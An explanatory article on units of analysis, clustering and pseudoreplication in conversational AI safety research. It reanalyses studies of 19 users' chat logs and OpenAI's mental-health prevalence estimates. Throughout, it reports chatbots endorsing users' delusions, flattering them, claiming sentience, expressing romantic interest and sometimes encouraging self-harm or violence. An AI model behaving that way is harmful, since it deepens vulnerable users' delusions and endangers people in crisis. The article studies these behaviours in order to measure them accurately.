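# Nested data and the unit of analysis in conversational safety research

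## Messages, conversations and users as units of analysis

Conversational safety research studies what happens when people talk to AI chatbots, such as how often a chatbot flatters its user, encourages a delusion or mishandles a mention of suicide. The data are mostly text, which researchers mostly label one message at a time. But each message belongs to a conversation, and each conversation belongs to a user. Statisticians call data nested when smaller units sit inside larger ones like this. A study's unit of analysis is the level about which it draws its conclusion (message, conversation, user or chatbot). Two messages from one user tend to resemble each other more than two messages from different users do, so counting messages overstates how much independent evidence a study has. Ecologists, survey statisticians and medical researchers encountered this problem decades before chatbots existed,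 and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

An invented dataset shows how far the choice of unit can move a headline figure. Suppose 100 people hand over their complete logs with one chatbot. Ninety are light users with 5 conversations each, and ten are heavy users with 55 each. Every conversation contains 10 replies from the chatbot, which makes 1,000 conversations and 10,000 replies. Raters flag any reply that endorses a delusional belief. Thirty of the light users turn out to have a single flagged reply. Each heavy user has nine conversations with three flagged replies apiece. All of the following are then true:

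- 3% of the chatbot's replies endorsed a delusion (300 of 10,000).
- 12% of conversations contained such a reply (120 of 1,000).
- 40% of users received such a reply (40 of 100).

Each of these figures is accurate. The figure for users also depends on how long the researchers observed them. If each of a chatbot's replies had an independent 1% chance of being bad, about 40% of users who received 50 replies would have seen at least one bad reply, as would nearly all users who received 550.

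### What a study observes, samples, assigns and concludes about

The unit of observation is what researchers measure, which in transcript research is usually a single message. The unit of sampling is what they draw from the population. A team that recruits volunteers and asks for their chat histories samples users, while a company that pulls random conversations from its servers samples conversations and may not know how many users they came from. Experiments also have a unit of random assignment, which is what researchers place in one condition or another by chance. Any of these units can differ from the unit of analysis.

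Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 volunteers to either a warm or a neutral chatbot, each volunteer has five conversations with it, and raters label every reply. The researchers observe replies, but they sample and assign people. If their conclusion is about how warmth affects people, they have 200 units, even if the raters label thousands of replies.

For experiments, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, offer the rule of thumb that "sample size is where you randomise". Their simplest example of a wrong count involves no randomisation. To find out whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice, a researcher could weigh one male and one female brain five times each, or weigh five of each once. Both plans yield ten numbers, but reweighing the same two brains gives almost no information about how the sexes differ.

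The rule holds only if researchers assign and treat each unit independently and the units do not influence one another. Replies within a conversation almost inevitably break the last condition, because a chatbot generates each reply from the text before it. If an experiment switched at random between warm and neutral replies within one conversation, a warm third reply would still be in the context when the model generated the fourth. When units influence one another like this, Lazic and colleagues suggest moving up a level, which here means randomising conversations, or users if the chatbot keeps a memory between sessions.

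Sometimes a study draws a conclusion about a higher level than any it replicated. Lazic and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis that outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice. Comparing one strain of each cannot test this, no matter how many mice run the maze, because any two strains may differ for reasons unrelated to inbreeding. The same goes for a claim that companion apps flatter people more than general-purpose assistants do. A study of one app and one assistant has a sample of one on each side, however many users it includes.

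### How much a correlated message is worth

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) explains independence with the example of estimating the average height in a population. Measuring ten unrelated people gives ten pieces of information, while measuring one person ten times gives one. Messages from one user fall somewhere between the two cases. Someone who came to discuss a conspiracy writes many messages about it, and after ten of them the eleventh adds little new information.

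The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, puts a number on the resemblance. Write each label as yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ. Here μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is the distance of user i's own average from that mean, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is left over for message j. If the aᵢ have variance τ² and the eᵢⱼ have variance σ², then

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

which is the share of the total variance that lies between users. Each user's messages form a cluster, a group of observations that share a source. At ρ = 0, knowing who wrote a message is no help in predicting its label. At ρ = 1 all of a user's messages carry the same label, and, as the online guide Rethinking Clinical Trials explains, a whole cluster is then worth a single data point.

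The cost of clustering follows in a few lines. Take k users with m messages each. The mean of one user's messages has variance τ² + σ²/m, the expression that *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (1998) gives for trials that randomise whole groups. Collecting more messages from that user shrinks the σ² part and leaves τ² alone. Because the users are independent of one another, the mean over all k of them has variance (τ² + σ²/m)/k. Now write s² for the total variance, so that τ² = ρs² and σ² = (1 − ρ)s². Substituting gives

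variance of the overall mean = (s²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor s²/km is the variance that km independent messages would give. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Dividing km by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

Suppose a study has 20 users with 50 messages each, raters flag 30% of the messages, and the ICC (ρ) is 0.2. Users' long-run rates then vary around 30% with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 messages give about as much information as 93 independent ones. Treating all the messages as independent gives a 95% margin of ±2.8 points. Accounting for the clustering multiplies that margin by the square root of 10.8, or about 3.3, to give ±9.3 points. This is still slightly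 too narrow because, with only 20 users, a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom is more appropriate than the normal distribution. Using it widens the margin to about ±10 points.

Collecting longer logs may help less than expected. In the table, the rate is fixed at 30% and ρ at 0.2, all calculations use the normal curve, and only the amount and shape of the data vary.

| Users | Messages per user | Total messages | Effective sample size | Margin assuming independence | Margin with clustering |
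|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | ±20.1 | ±20.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 | ±6.4 | ±10.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 | ±2.8 | ±9.3 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 99 | ±0.9 | ±9.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 | ±2.8 | ±4.8 |

As m grows, the effective sample size, km/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], approaches k/ρ, which for these 20 users is 20/0.2 = 100. More messages from the same people cannot raise it above that limit. Spreading the same 1,000 messages over 100 users almost quadruples the effective sample size. Medical trials that randomise whole practices or hospitals have the same kind of limit. In an example from *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, a trial designed to detect a rise from 40% to 50% has 15 clusters in each arm and an ICC of 0.05. Its chance of detecting that rise cannot exceed about 62%, however many patients each cluster contains.

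Even a small ρ can inflate the variance substantially when clusters are large, because the design effect multiplies ρ by the cluster size. With 500 messages per user, a ρ of only 0.01 makes the variance about six times as large. Whether a study can safely ignore clustering therefore depends on both ρ and cluster size.

The results above apply to averages and to comparisons between groups of different users. When a study compares replies within users, correlation can make the comparison more precise. If each user receives both a warm and a neutral reply, the term aᵢ is the same for both and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference between two replies to one user has variance 2σ², compared with 2(τ² + σ²) for replies to two different users.

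### Pseudoreplication

Reporting ±2.8 when the data support only ±9.3 is false precision. This error usually comes from treating repeated observations of one unit as if they were independent units. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) named this practice pseudoreplication. In one of the paper's examples, an experimenter wants to know whether maple leaves on a lake bottom rot at different speeds at depths of one metre and ten metres, and places eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags is valid, but it can show only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

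Hurlbert objects to combining a design with an analysis that does not suit it. He accepts unreplicated experiments, since whole lakes are hard to replicate, but objects to the "unmerited veneer of rigor" that a significance test gives them. By the same standard, a close reading of three people's chat logs is respectable work, but it is a mistake to calculate a p-value from their 40,000 messages and treat it as a finding about users.

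Another of his examples shows why the problem gets worse with larger datasets. A field consists of two halves with slightly different beetle densities, 52 and 50 per square metre. An experimenter sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, takes samples from both halves and runs a t test. With 3 samples per half, the test gives a false positive 6% of the time, close to the nominal 5%. With 30 samples the figure is 16%, and with 300 it is 88%. The extra samples make the test more likely to detect the difference between the halves, which has nothing to do with the herbicide. If the experimenter instead assigns many small plots to the herbicide at random, the false-positive rate stays at 5% for any number of plots.

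Hurlbert reviewed 176 ecological field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics. The statistical point was already old, and in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993) he recalled that a reviewer had found "nothing new" in the manuscript. Lazic later found the same error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, and suspected it in another 36% that reported too little to tell. In his example, researchers test ten rats, in two groups, on three days each. They treat the 30 measurements as independent and report a difference with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.045. With ten rats there are only 8 degrees of freedom, and the same test statistic gives p = 0.069.

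Pseudoreplication may persist partly because correcting it seems to change the research question. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* that researchers may resist the appropriate methods when their hypothesis is about the lower-level units. For example, a hypothesis about rat pups seems a poor match for an analysis whose sample size is the number of mothers. Chatbot researchers with a hypothesis about messages are in a similar position.

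Researchers also disagree about what counts as a replicate. Lazic and colleagues accept designs in which one mouse receives both treatments repeatedly, in random order, and count each treatment period towards the sample size. A published reply, *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, points out that the periods still share the mouse's genes, age and surroundings. If the aim is to learn about mice in general, counting them separately can raise the false-positive rate. The reply seems right that the answer depends on the target population. Forty randomised sessions with one person can show how a chatbot affects that person, but in a study of users in general they are good measurements of a single user.

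*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026; first circulated in 2025) applies the concept of pseudoreplication to language models. Psychologists had begun to give models personality questionnaires and reasoning tasks, and it was easy to treat a thousand responses like a thousand participants, which Lin calls pseudoreplication. One model that answers 40 prompts in a single session produces 40 observations in one cluster, just as one participant who reads 40 sentences does. The experimental unit, Lin's term for the smallest thing a researcher independently samples or manipulates, depends on the design. It is the model in a comparison of models, the prompt condition in a study of wording, and the session in a test of whether a model repeats itself.

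Lin asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the ICC so that readers can judge the error bars. He cautions that the ICC reflects how much people differ when the clusters are people, but reflects randomness in the model's text generation in repeated runs of one model on fixed prompts. Logs of real users contain both kinds of variation, so an ICC from a laboratory benchmark is a poor guide to the ICC in such logs.

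### Two errors that wider error bars leave in place

Clustered standard errors allow for any pattern of correlation within a cluster, so they can correct false precision when there are enough clusters. They do not help when the estimate itself measures the wrong quantity.

In the invented dataset, ten heavy users account for 270 of the 300 flagged replies. The pooled rate, the share of all replies that raters flagged, is 3%, while the per-user mean rate, the average of each user's own share, is 1.1%. The gap between them equals the covariance between users' message counts and their rates, divided by the average message count. It disappears when heavy and light users have the same rates on average, or when everyone contributes the same number of messages, as in the worked example with 20 users. Otherwise, a bigger sample estimates the gap more precisely but doesn't remove it.

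A company that wants to know how many bad replies it sends each day needs the pooled rate, while someone asking what share of an average user's replies are bad needs the per-user mean. It is a mistake to compute the pooled rate and then draw conclusions about the typical user.

The other error is to turn a rate over messages into a statement about how many people something happens to. In the earlier example of 20 users with 50 messages each and a 30% rate, every user might have 15 flagged messages, or six users might have only flagged messages and the other fourteen none. The pooled rate and the per-user mean are 30% in both cases, because every user contributes the same number of messages, but the problem affects all 20 users in the first case and only six in the second. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to know which user each message belongs to.

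The reverse mistake, famous in sociology, is to draw conclusions about individuals from data about groups. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) demonstrated it with the 1930 US census. Among individuals, being foreign-born had a slightly positive correlation with being illiterate (0.118). About 10% of foreign-born people aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born. But the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across nine large census divisions. Someone who had only the regional percentages would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than natives.

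The correlation between race and illiteracy was positive at every level, but it rose from 0.203 among individuals to 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions. Robinson explained that a region's percentages determine only the totals, such as how many immigrants and how many illiterate people live there. They don't determine how many people are both, and the individual correlation depends on that number. The term "ecological fallacy", for an inference from group figures to individuals, dates only from 1958, according to *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*.

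Transcript researchers usually draw conclusions about users from data on messages. Epidemiologists call the mistaken form of this inference the atomistic fallacy. Suppose that within every user's log, the chatbot flatters most when the user says something delusional. Flattery and delusion would then go together across messages, but users who receive more flattery would not necessarily hold more delusions. The chatbot might give the most flattery overall to people who want help with cover letters, in which case the correlation across users could be zero or negative.

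### Nested and crossed groupings

So far, each message has belonged to one user, and each user has formed one cluster. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What is an intracluster correlation coefficient?*, describe nesting as the result of sampling from one or more layers of pre-existing groups. Many safety studies also contain what statisticians call crossed factors, which are groupings where neither is nested within the other.

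| Groupings | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and conversations | Nested | Each message belongs to one conversation |
| Conversations and users | Nested | Each conversation belongs to one user |
| Questions and models | Crossed | Every model answers every question |
| Transcripts and raters | Depends on the design | Crossed if every rater scores every transcript, nested if each transcript goes to a single rater |

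When factors such as model and question are crossed, two answers may be alike because the same model gave them or because they respond to the same unusually leading question. An analysis that groups the data by model alone misses the similarity due to the questions. Mixed-effects models, which are regressions with a separate random term for each grouping, can represent both sources of similarity.

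How much evidence a study provides depends on which grouping it generalises over. For *GYROval*, a recent benchmark of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty language models the same short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second randomness setting. The team used the scenario as the unit of analysis, which suits claims about how these particular models respond to scenarios of this kind. A claim about language models in general would require treating each model as a cluster, which would give the study between 11 and 20 clusters. Didenko and colleagues note that with so few clusters, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

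## Chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group for such users, and others had appeared in widely read news stories about chatbots and delusions. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067.

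The team wrote an inventory of 28 codes, which are yes-or-no labels for single messages. Some codes apply to users, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others to the chatbot, such as claiming to be sentient or endorsing a delusion. A language model scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, and the team counted a code as present if its score reached a cutoff of 7 or 9, depending on the code. To check the labels, team members rated 560 messages, 20 per code, half of them flagged by the model and half chosen at random. The model matched the majority of three raters on 77.9% of the messages, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.566. Agreement among the raters was only slightly better, at 0.613 on a similar measure. Among the 280 random messages, the model flagged 49 and the raters flagged 25, so the prevalence figures may be too high.

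Readers can easily mistake the 19 users for 19 conversations. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a news item from the university's AI institute, refers to transcripts of "19 real conversations", which understates the number of conversations by a factor of 250. For questions about people, though, the real sample size is closer to 19 than to the 391,562 messages.

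### Logs of very different lengths

An appendix table lists the number of messages in each participant's log. The largest log has 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and the two largest together have 48%. The five smallest together have 3,406, less than 1%.

The design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ assumes that every user contributes the same number of messages, m. To extend it, write nᵢ for the number of messages from participant i and N for the total. The pooled rate gives participant i's deviation aᵢ a weight of nᵢ/N, so its variance is

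τ² × Σnᵢ²/N² + σ²/N.

Substituting τ² = ρs² and σ² = (1 − ρ)s² gives

(s²/N) × [1 + (m* − 1)ρ], where m* = Σnᵢ²/Σnᵢ.

The formula is the same as before with m* in place of m. m* is the average size of the log that a randomly chosen message comes from. Here it is about 60,400 messages, compared with a mean log size of 20,600 and a median of 12,062, because most messages come from a few huge logs.

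Moore and colleagues do not report ρ, so the values in the table are assumptions. The last column applies to the per-user mean rate, which weights all 19 participants equally. The calculation for that column assumes that a participant's rate is unrelated to the length of their log.

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size, pooled rate | Effective sample size, per-user mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 647 | 1,760 |
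| 0.05 | 130 | 374 |
| 0.1 | 65 | 189 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 19 |

The number of messages barely affects these figures, as was also true for logs of equal length. The values in the middle column are very close to 6.5/ρ, and those in the last column to 19/ρ. As ρ approaches 1, the pooled rate becomes about as precise as a rate from 6.5 equally weighted participants, because the two largest logs outweigh most of the others.

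For a code that applies to 30% of messages, treating all 391,562 messages as independent would give a margin of error of ±0.14 percentage points, but at ρ = 0.05 the margin is ±7.9 points. At this ρ, deleting the largest log would remove almost a third of the data but make the pooled rate more precise, because the effective sample size would rise from 130 to 164. Messages within one conversation are probably more alike than messages from the same user's different conversations, which would lower the effective sample sizes further.

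Moore and colleagues avoid false precision in their main prevalence chart by analyzing the data at the user level, even though the labels are on messages. They calculate each participant's rate, average the 19 rates, and base the confidence intervals on how much the participants differ.

### Pooled and per-user rates of romantic messages

For some codes, the pooled rate differs greatly from the per-user mean. On average, 9.1% of the chatbot messages in a participant's log expressed romantic interest in the user. The logs contain 45,086 such messages, which is 11.5% of all messages, including those the users wrote. If chatbots wrote about half of the messages, the pooled rate among chatbot messages is about 23%. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that uses the same logs, reports 174,636 chatbot messages, which would make the rate 26%. However, it attributes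 all of those messages to GPT-4o or GPT-5, so the count probably leaves out logs that don't record the model.

Comparing the romantic code with another code avoids the uncertainty about the denominator. The team flagged 21,580 chatbot messages for platonic affinity, meaning the chatbot stressed a friendship or partnership with the user. Romantic messages were more than twice as common by total count, but the average participant's log had a slightly higher rate of platonic messages (10.8%) than of romantic ones (9.1%).

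The two rates differ because romance was concentrated in the longer logs. As in the invented dataset, the gap between them depends on the covariance between log length and rate, so it also sets a minimum for ρ. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, a gap of 14 points (23% minus 9%) requires the participants' romantic rates to have a standard deviation of at least 10 points. With an average rate of 9.1%, ρ must then be at least 0.12 among these participants, assuming that chatbots wrote half of each log. A ρ of 0.1 is therefore not a pessimistic assumption for romantic messages, although it might be for other codes.

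According to the abstract, users showed delusional thinking in "15.5% of user messages". This figure equals the per-user mean in the appendix, although the wording suggests a pooled rate. The same is true of the 21.2% of chatbot messages in which chatbots reportedly misrepresented themselves as sentient. The published percentages cannot all be pooled rates, because they imply different totals. If the 50,613 messages about sentience were 21.2% of all chatbot messages, there would be about 239,000 chatbot messages. If the 75,450 messages that attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation were 37.5%, there would be about 201,000.

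For delusional thinking, the wording makes little difference. Users sent 27,677 such messages, about 14% of all user messages if users wrote half of the total. Misreading the romantic figure of 9.1% as a share of all chatbot messages would cause a much larger error, by a factor of at least two on the same assumption.

### Counting the participants affected

The number of participants counted as showing a behavior depends on how many messages the count requires. Moore and colleagues write in one passage that all 19 logs contained messages in which the user expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 of the 19 participants expressed such interest. The first count seems to include anyone with at least one such message, and the second only those with at least five. The appendix reports the share of participants with more than four messages for each code, and for romantic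 interest that share is 79%, or 15 of 19.

Either threshold can be reasonable, but whether a participant meets it depends on the length of the log. The smallest log has 125 messages, perhaps 62 of them from the user. At this code's average rate of 5.8%, it would contain three or four romantic messages, too few to meet the higher threshold. A participant with 60,000 messages would meet it at a rate of only 0.01%.

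The lower threshold is also sensitive to labelling errors. If the language model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would find about 60 false examples among 60,000 messages. Nearly every long log would then have at least one flagged message for nearly every code, regardless of what the user wrote. Requiring five messages would not solve this, because 60 errors is well above five. For large logs, it would be safer to base the threshold on the proportion of messages flagged or have a person check each flagged message.

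Two authors checked the codes for suicidal and violent thoughts by hand. They read every user message that the model had flagged and kept 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Three participants had more than four of the suicidal messages, and two had more than four of the violent ones. More participants may have had at least one, but Moore and colleagues do not report that number.

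A confidence interval for the proportion of participants whose logs contain a behaviour at least uses the right unit of analysis. If the 19 users were a random sample of some population, finding a behaviour in all of them would be compatible with a true share as low as 82%, and finding it in 15 would be compatible with a share from about 57% to 91%. But they are not a random sample, and no formula for standard errors can account for that.

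### Clustered standard errors and conversation length

Moore and colleagues also asked whether certain kinds of message go with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted a regression in which each message is one row:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error.

The exponential of β₁ is the ratio of the remaining conversation length after a message with the code to the remaining length after a message without it, at the same relative position. The ratio was more than two for romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot. The rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

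The rows are far from independent. If 100 messages remain after one message, 99 remain after the next. In a conversation of L messages, L(1 − f) remain once a fraction f is complete, and the logarithm of that is log L + log(1 − f). The regression already controls for f, at least linearly, so the variation left to explain is mostly in log L, which is the same for every message in a conversation, including all 5,067 in the longest one.

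The regression mainly detects whether messages with a given code tend to occur in long conversations. A romantic message that first appeared near the end of a very long conversation would still push β₁ upwards, so the regression gives little evidence that romance makes people stay in the conversation. The abstract's claim that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement" is suitably cautious.

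To calculate error bars, the team clustered the standard errors by participant. Let X be the table of predictors, with one row per message and a column of ones for β₀. Let X_g and e_g be participant g's rows and residuals, where a residual is the gap between an observed value and the regression's prediction. The clustered variance of the coefficients is

V = (XᵀX)⁻¹ × [Σ_g (X_gᵀe_g)(X_gᵀe_g)ᵀ] × (XᵀX)⁻¹,

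and the standard errors are the square roots of its diagonal entries. The important step is in the square brackets. For each participant, the formula adds up the residuals, weighted by the predictors, and only then squares the total. If a participant's conversations are all longer than the regression predicts, the residuals accumulate and the standard error grows. A formula that assumed independence would square each message's residual first and lose this pattern. For a simple average, the whole expression reduces to Σ_g(Σ_j e_gj)²/N².

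However, the formula estimates the variation between participants from only 19 totals, and a few of them dominate in this dataset. A large log also pulls the fitted line towards itself, which makes its residuals too small.

This bias can be calculated for a simple pooled average if participants' long-run rates vary equally around a common mean and the logs are long enough to make the remaining noise negligible. With 19 equally sized logs, the clustered variance estimate would average 18/19 of the true variance, and the standard correction, multiplying by 19/18, would remove the shortfall. With the actual log sizes, the estimate averages only 68% of the true variance, or 71% after the correction, which makes the standard error about 15% too small. The bias for β₁ may be smaller or larger, depending on how each code is spread across the logs.

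Cluster-based intervals have performed poorly with few clusters on real data too. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark in which many problems are variants of the same template. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, an approach closely related to clustered standard errors. The intervals contained the true score 93% of the time when the problems came from 20 templates, but 85% of the time when they came from 10. Each template supplied the same number of problems, whereas the participants here supplied different amounts of data.

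Statisticians have two common remedies. The first is CR2, a corrected variance formula that enlarges each cluster's residuals according to how strongly that cluster influences the fit. For a simple average, it divides a participant's squared total by one minus that participant's share of the messages, so the largest log's contribution grows by 45%. In the calculation above, this raises the average variance estimate from 68% to about 87% of the true variance. The second remedy, usually combined with CR2, is a t distribution that has fewer degrees of freedom when clusters are uneven, which widens the intervals further.

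The other remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap. The analyst first fits the regression with β₁ fixed at zero. For each participant, the analyst then either keeps all the residuals as they are or reverses all their signs, with equal probability. Adding the residuals back to the predictions creates an artificial dataset in which β₁ is zero but each log keeps its internal pattern. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the test statistic tends to be by chance.

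Both methods still rely on the clusters present, as Qiu notes, so neither can supply information about people outside the sample. When one participant has 31% of the rows, a simple additional check is to leave out each participant in turn and see whether the result holds. *DelusionEval* later did this. It tested newer models on up to 50 short excerpts per code from the logs, with between 3 and 99 excerpts per participant. Its main comparisons between models of different ages and sizes kept the same sign whichever participant was left out. It computed confidence intervals by resampling participants and the conversations within them. Extra reasoning in one model came with a drop of 2.6 points in delusional replies, but this effect could not be distinguished from zero (the interval ran from −5.5 to 0.4).

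Clustered standard errors also do not establish whether β₁ reflects differences between messages or between people. Among participants with more than one conversation, the median conversation length ranges from 6 to 196 messages. Some people continue a single thread for weeks, while others start a new one for every question. If the people who keep long threads also tend to be the ones with romantic chatbots, β₁ will be positive even if romance and conversation length are unrelated within each person's log. The published equation has no term for the participant. Adding a separate intercept for each participant would restrict the comparison to conversations with the same person, so the five participants who supplied only one conversation would contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

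### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Moore and colleagues checked whether chatbots gave certain kinds of reply within the next three messages after a user expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. Chatbots discouraged self-harm after 56.4% of suicidal messages and encouraged or facilitated it after 9.9%.

The paper gives the rate of encouraging violence as 17% of cases in one sentence of the results, but as 33.3% in a figure caption, which also gives 16.7% for discouraging violence. Moore and colleagues repeat the caption's figures on their later project page, so the 17% looks like the rate of discouragement, rounded and attached to the wrong behaviour.

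The team calculated these percentages without clustering, treating each suicidal or violent message as an independent trial that succeeds if the reply in question follows. They started from a weak prior equivalent to two imaginary trials at the reply's overall rate in the logs, so the estimate for s successes in n trials is (s + 2p)/(n + 2), where p is that overall rate. Working backwards from the published figures gives encouragement after 28 of the 82 violent messages and 7 of the 69 suicidal ones. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for 33.3% would run from about 24% to 44%.

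The trials are not independent. Someone in a crisis may send several violent messages in a row, so a single reply may fall within three messages of more than one of them. Only two participants had more than four violent messages, and only three had more than four suicidal ones. Suppose, for illustration, that two people sent 41 violent messages each and that the intraclass correlation (ρ) was 0.2. The design effect would be 9, the effective sample size would be about nine, and the margin of error would grow from ±10 points to ±31. Even this margin is too narrow, because two people are too few to reliably estimate how much people differ.

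The interval from 24% to 44% could describe how chatbots would respond to further messages like these from the same few people, if the repeated messages were independent. It has little meaning for users in general. The labels are also uncertain, because the team checked the users' messages by hand but not all of the replies. In the validation sample, raters confirmed only three of the ten messages the model flagged as facilitating violence.

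In a related analysis, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as at baseline to express it within the next three messages. The team calculated the three-message baseline by assuming that messages were independent, which they acknowledge is inaccurate. They note that the assumption probably makes the baseline too high and the contrast too small, which is correct if messages come in streaks.

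The baseline rate of romantic replies covers all 19 logs, including those with little romance, so comparing it with the rate after romantic user messages can exaggerate the difference. For example, two participants might have logs of equal length. One chatbot is romantic in half of its replies, whatever the user has just written, and the other never is. Only the first participant writes romantic messages. The overall rate of romantic replies is 25%, but the rate after a romantic user message is 50%, so the rate appears to double even though neither chatbot's replies depend on what the user wrote. Comparing each participant with their own baseline would remove this effect. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate model to study how users and chatbots influence each other's false beliefs.

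### What 19 logs can establish

The counts need accurate labels but no standard errors if they are used only to describe these 19 logs. They show that widely used chatbots repeatedly endorsed delusions and claimed to be sentient in real conversations with people who later reported harm. The model flagged more than four messages as endorsing a delusion in every participant's logs. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. Researchers don't need a random sample to show that such things happen, and the team's quotations from the logs are stronger evidence of this than any of the percentages.

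The logs can't show how common these experiences are among chatbot users. Moore and colleagues say that their sample is small and unrepresentative and that the experiences may be rare. They had no diagnoses or data on mental health outcomes, and the logs often cover only part of a person's chatbot use. They warn against using their codes to tell delusional logs from ordinary ones, because many of the behaviours also occur in harmless conversations. Without logs from comparable users who came to no harm, we can't tell whether flattery in 70% of a chatbot's messages is unusual.

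GPT-5 continued to produce sycophantic and delusional messages, but the researchers did not think they had enough data to say whether it differed from GPT-4o. Only one participant is recorded as talking mostly to GPT-5, so comparing the two models would partly mean comparing that person with everyone else.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the person as its unit of analysis. It analysed 185 reports of harm, each about one affected person, that a support group called the Human Line Project had collected through an online form. About half came from friends, partners or relatives. Raters found descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 reports (55%), and in 50 of those they also found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

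No participant can dominate this dataset by writing a lot, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±7 points for the 55%. That margin applies only to people who would fill in a form about chatbot harm, or have someone do it for them. Morrin and colleagues caution against treating their results as estimates of prevalence or as evidence that chatbots caused the harm.

The share of delusional cases with validation, 49%, also seems low compared with the chat logs, where every participant received flagged endorsements. The two figures are compatible because a short account written months later will leave out much of what a chatbot wrote. Morrin and colleagues warn that an outcome missing from a report may still have occurred. The logs preserve what the chatbot wrote, but for far fewer people.

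## OpenAI's mental-health figures by user and by message

The 19 logs could not show how common such experiences are. OpenAI is better placed to find out because it can run classifiers (programs that label text automatically) on conversations from all ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of warning sign, each as a share of users and of messages.

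| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The user figure covers people whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal ideation.

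OpenAI calls the numbers an initial analysis and warns that they "may change materially" as its definitions and methods develop. It also notes that some users and messages fall into more than one category. In the post, OpenAI does not report how many users or messages it classified, the classifiers' error rates, or whether a single flagged message was enough for a user to count.

OpenAI does not seem to have updated these estimates. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figures. An October 2026 release covered how much time teenagers spend on ChatGPT. Fewer than 2% of them used it for over three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

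OpenAI's estimates could change a lot under a different definition. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, applied two definitions to the same 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. According to epocrates' summary, *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), 0.21% of conversations involved an identifiable person seeking help with a psychological problem, but 4.90% had some mental health content.

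### How the two rates are related

Suppose U people use ChatGPT in a given week and send an average of n messages each. Call a user affected if the classifier flags at least one of their messages, and let u be the share of users who are affected. Let v be the average number of messages an affected user sends, divided by n. Let s be the share of affected users' messages that the classifier flags.

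There are uU affected users. Together they send uU × vn messages, and the classifier flags a share s of those. Dividing by the total number of messages, Un, gives

message rate = u × v × s.

This is arithmetic and doesn't assume independence, but both rates must use the same definition and cover the same week.

For psychosis and mania, v × s is 0.01/0.07, or about 0.14, which is consistent with at least two patterns of use. If affected users send an average number of messages, the classifier flags about one in seven of their messages, which suggests people who use ChatGPT largely to talk about what is troubling them. If they send five times the average, it flags only about 3% of their messages, which suggests heavy users whose symptoms show up now and then.

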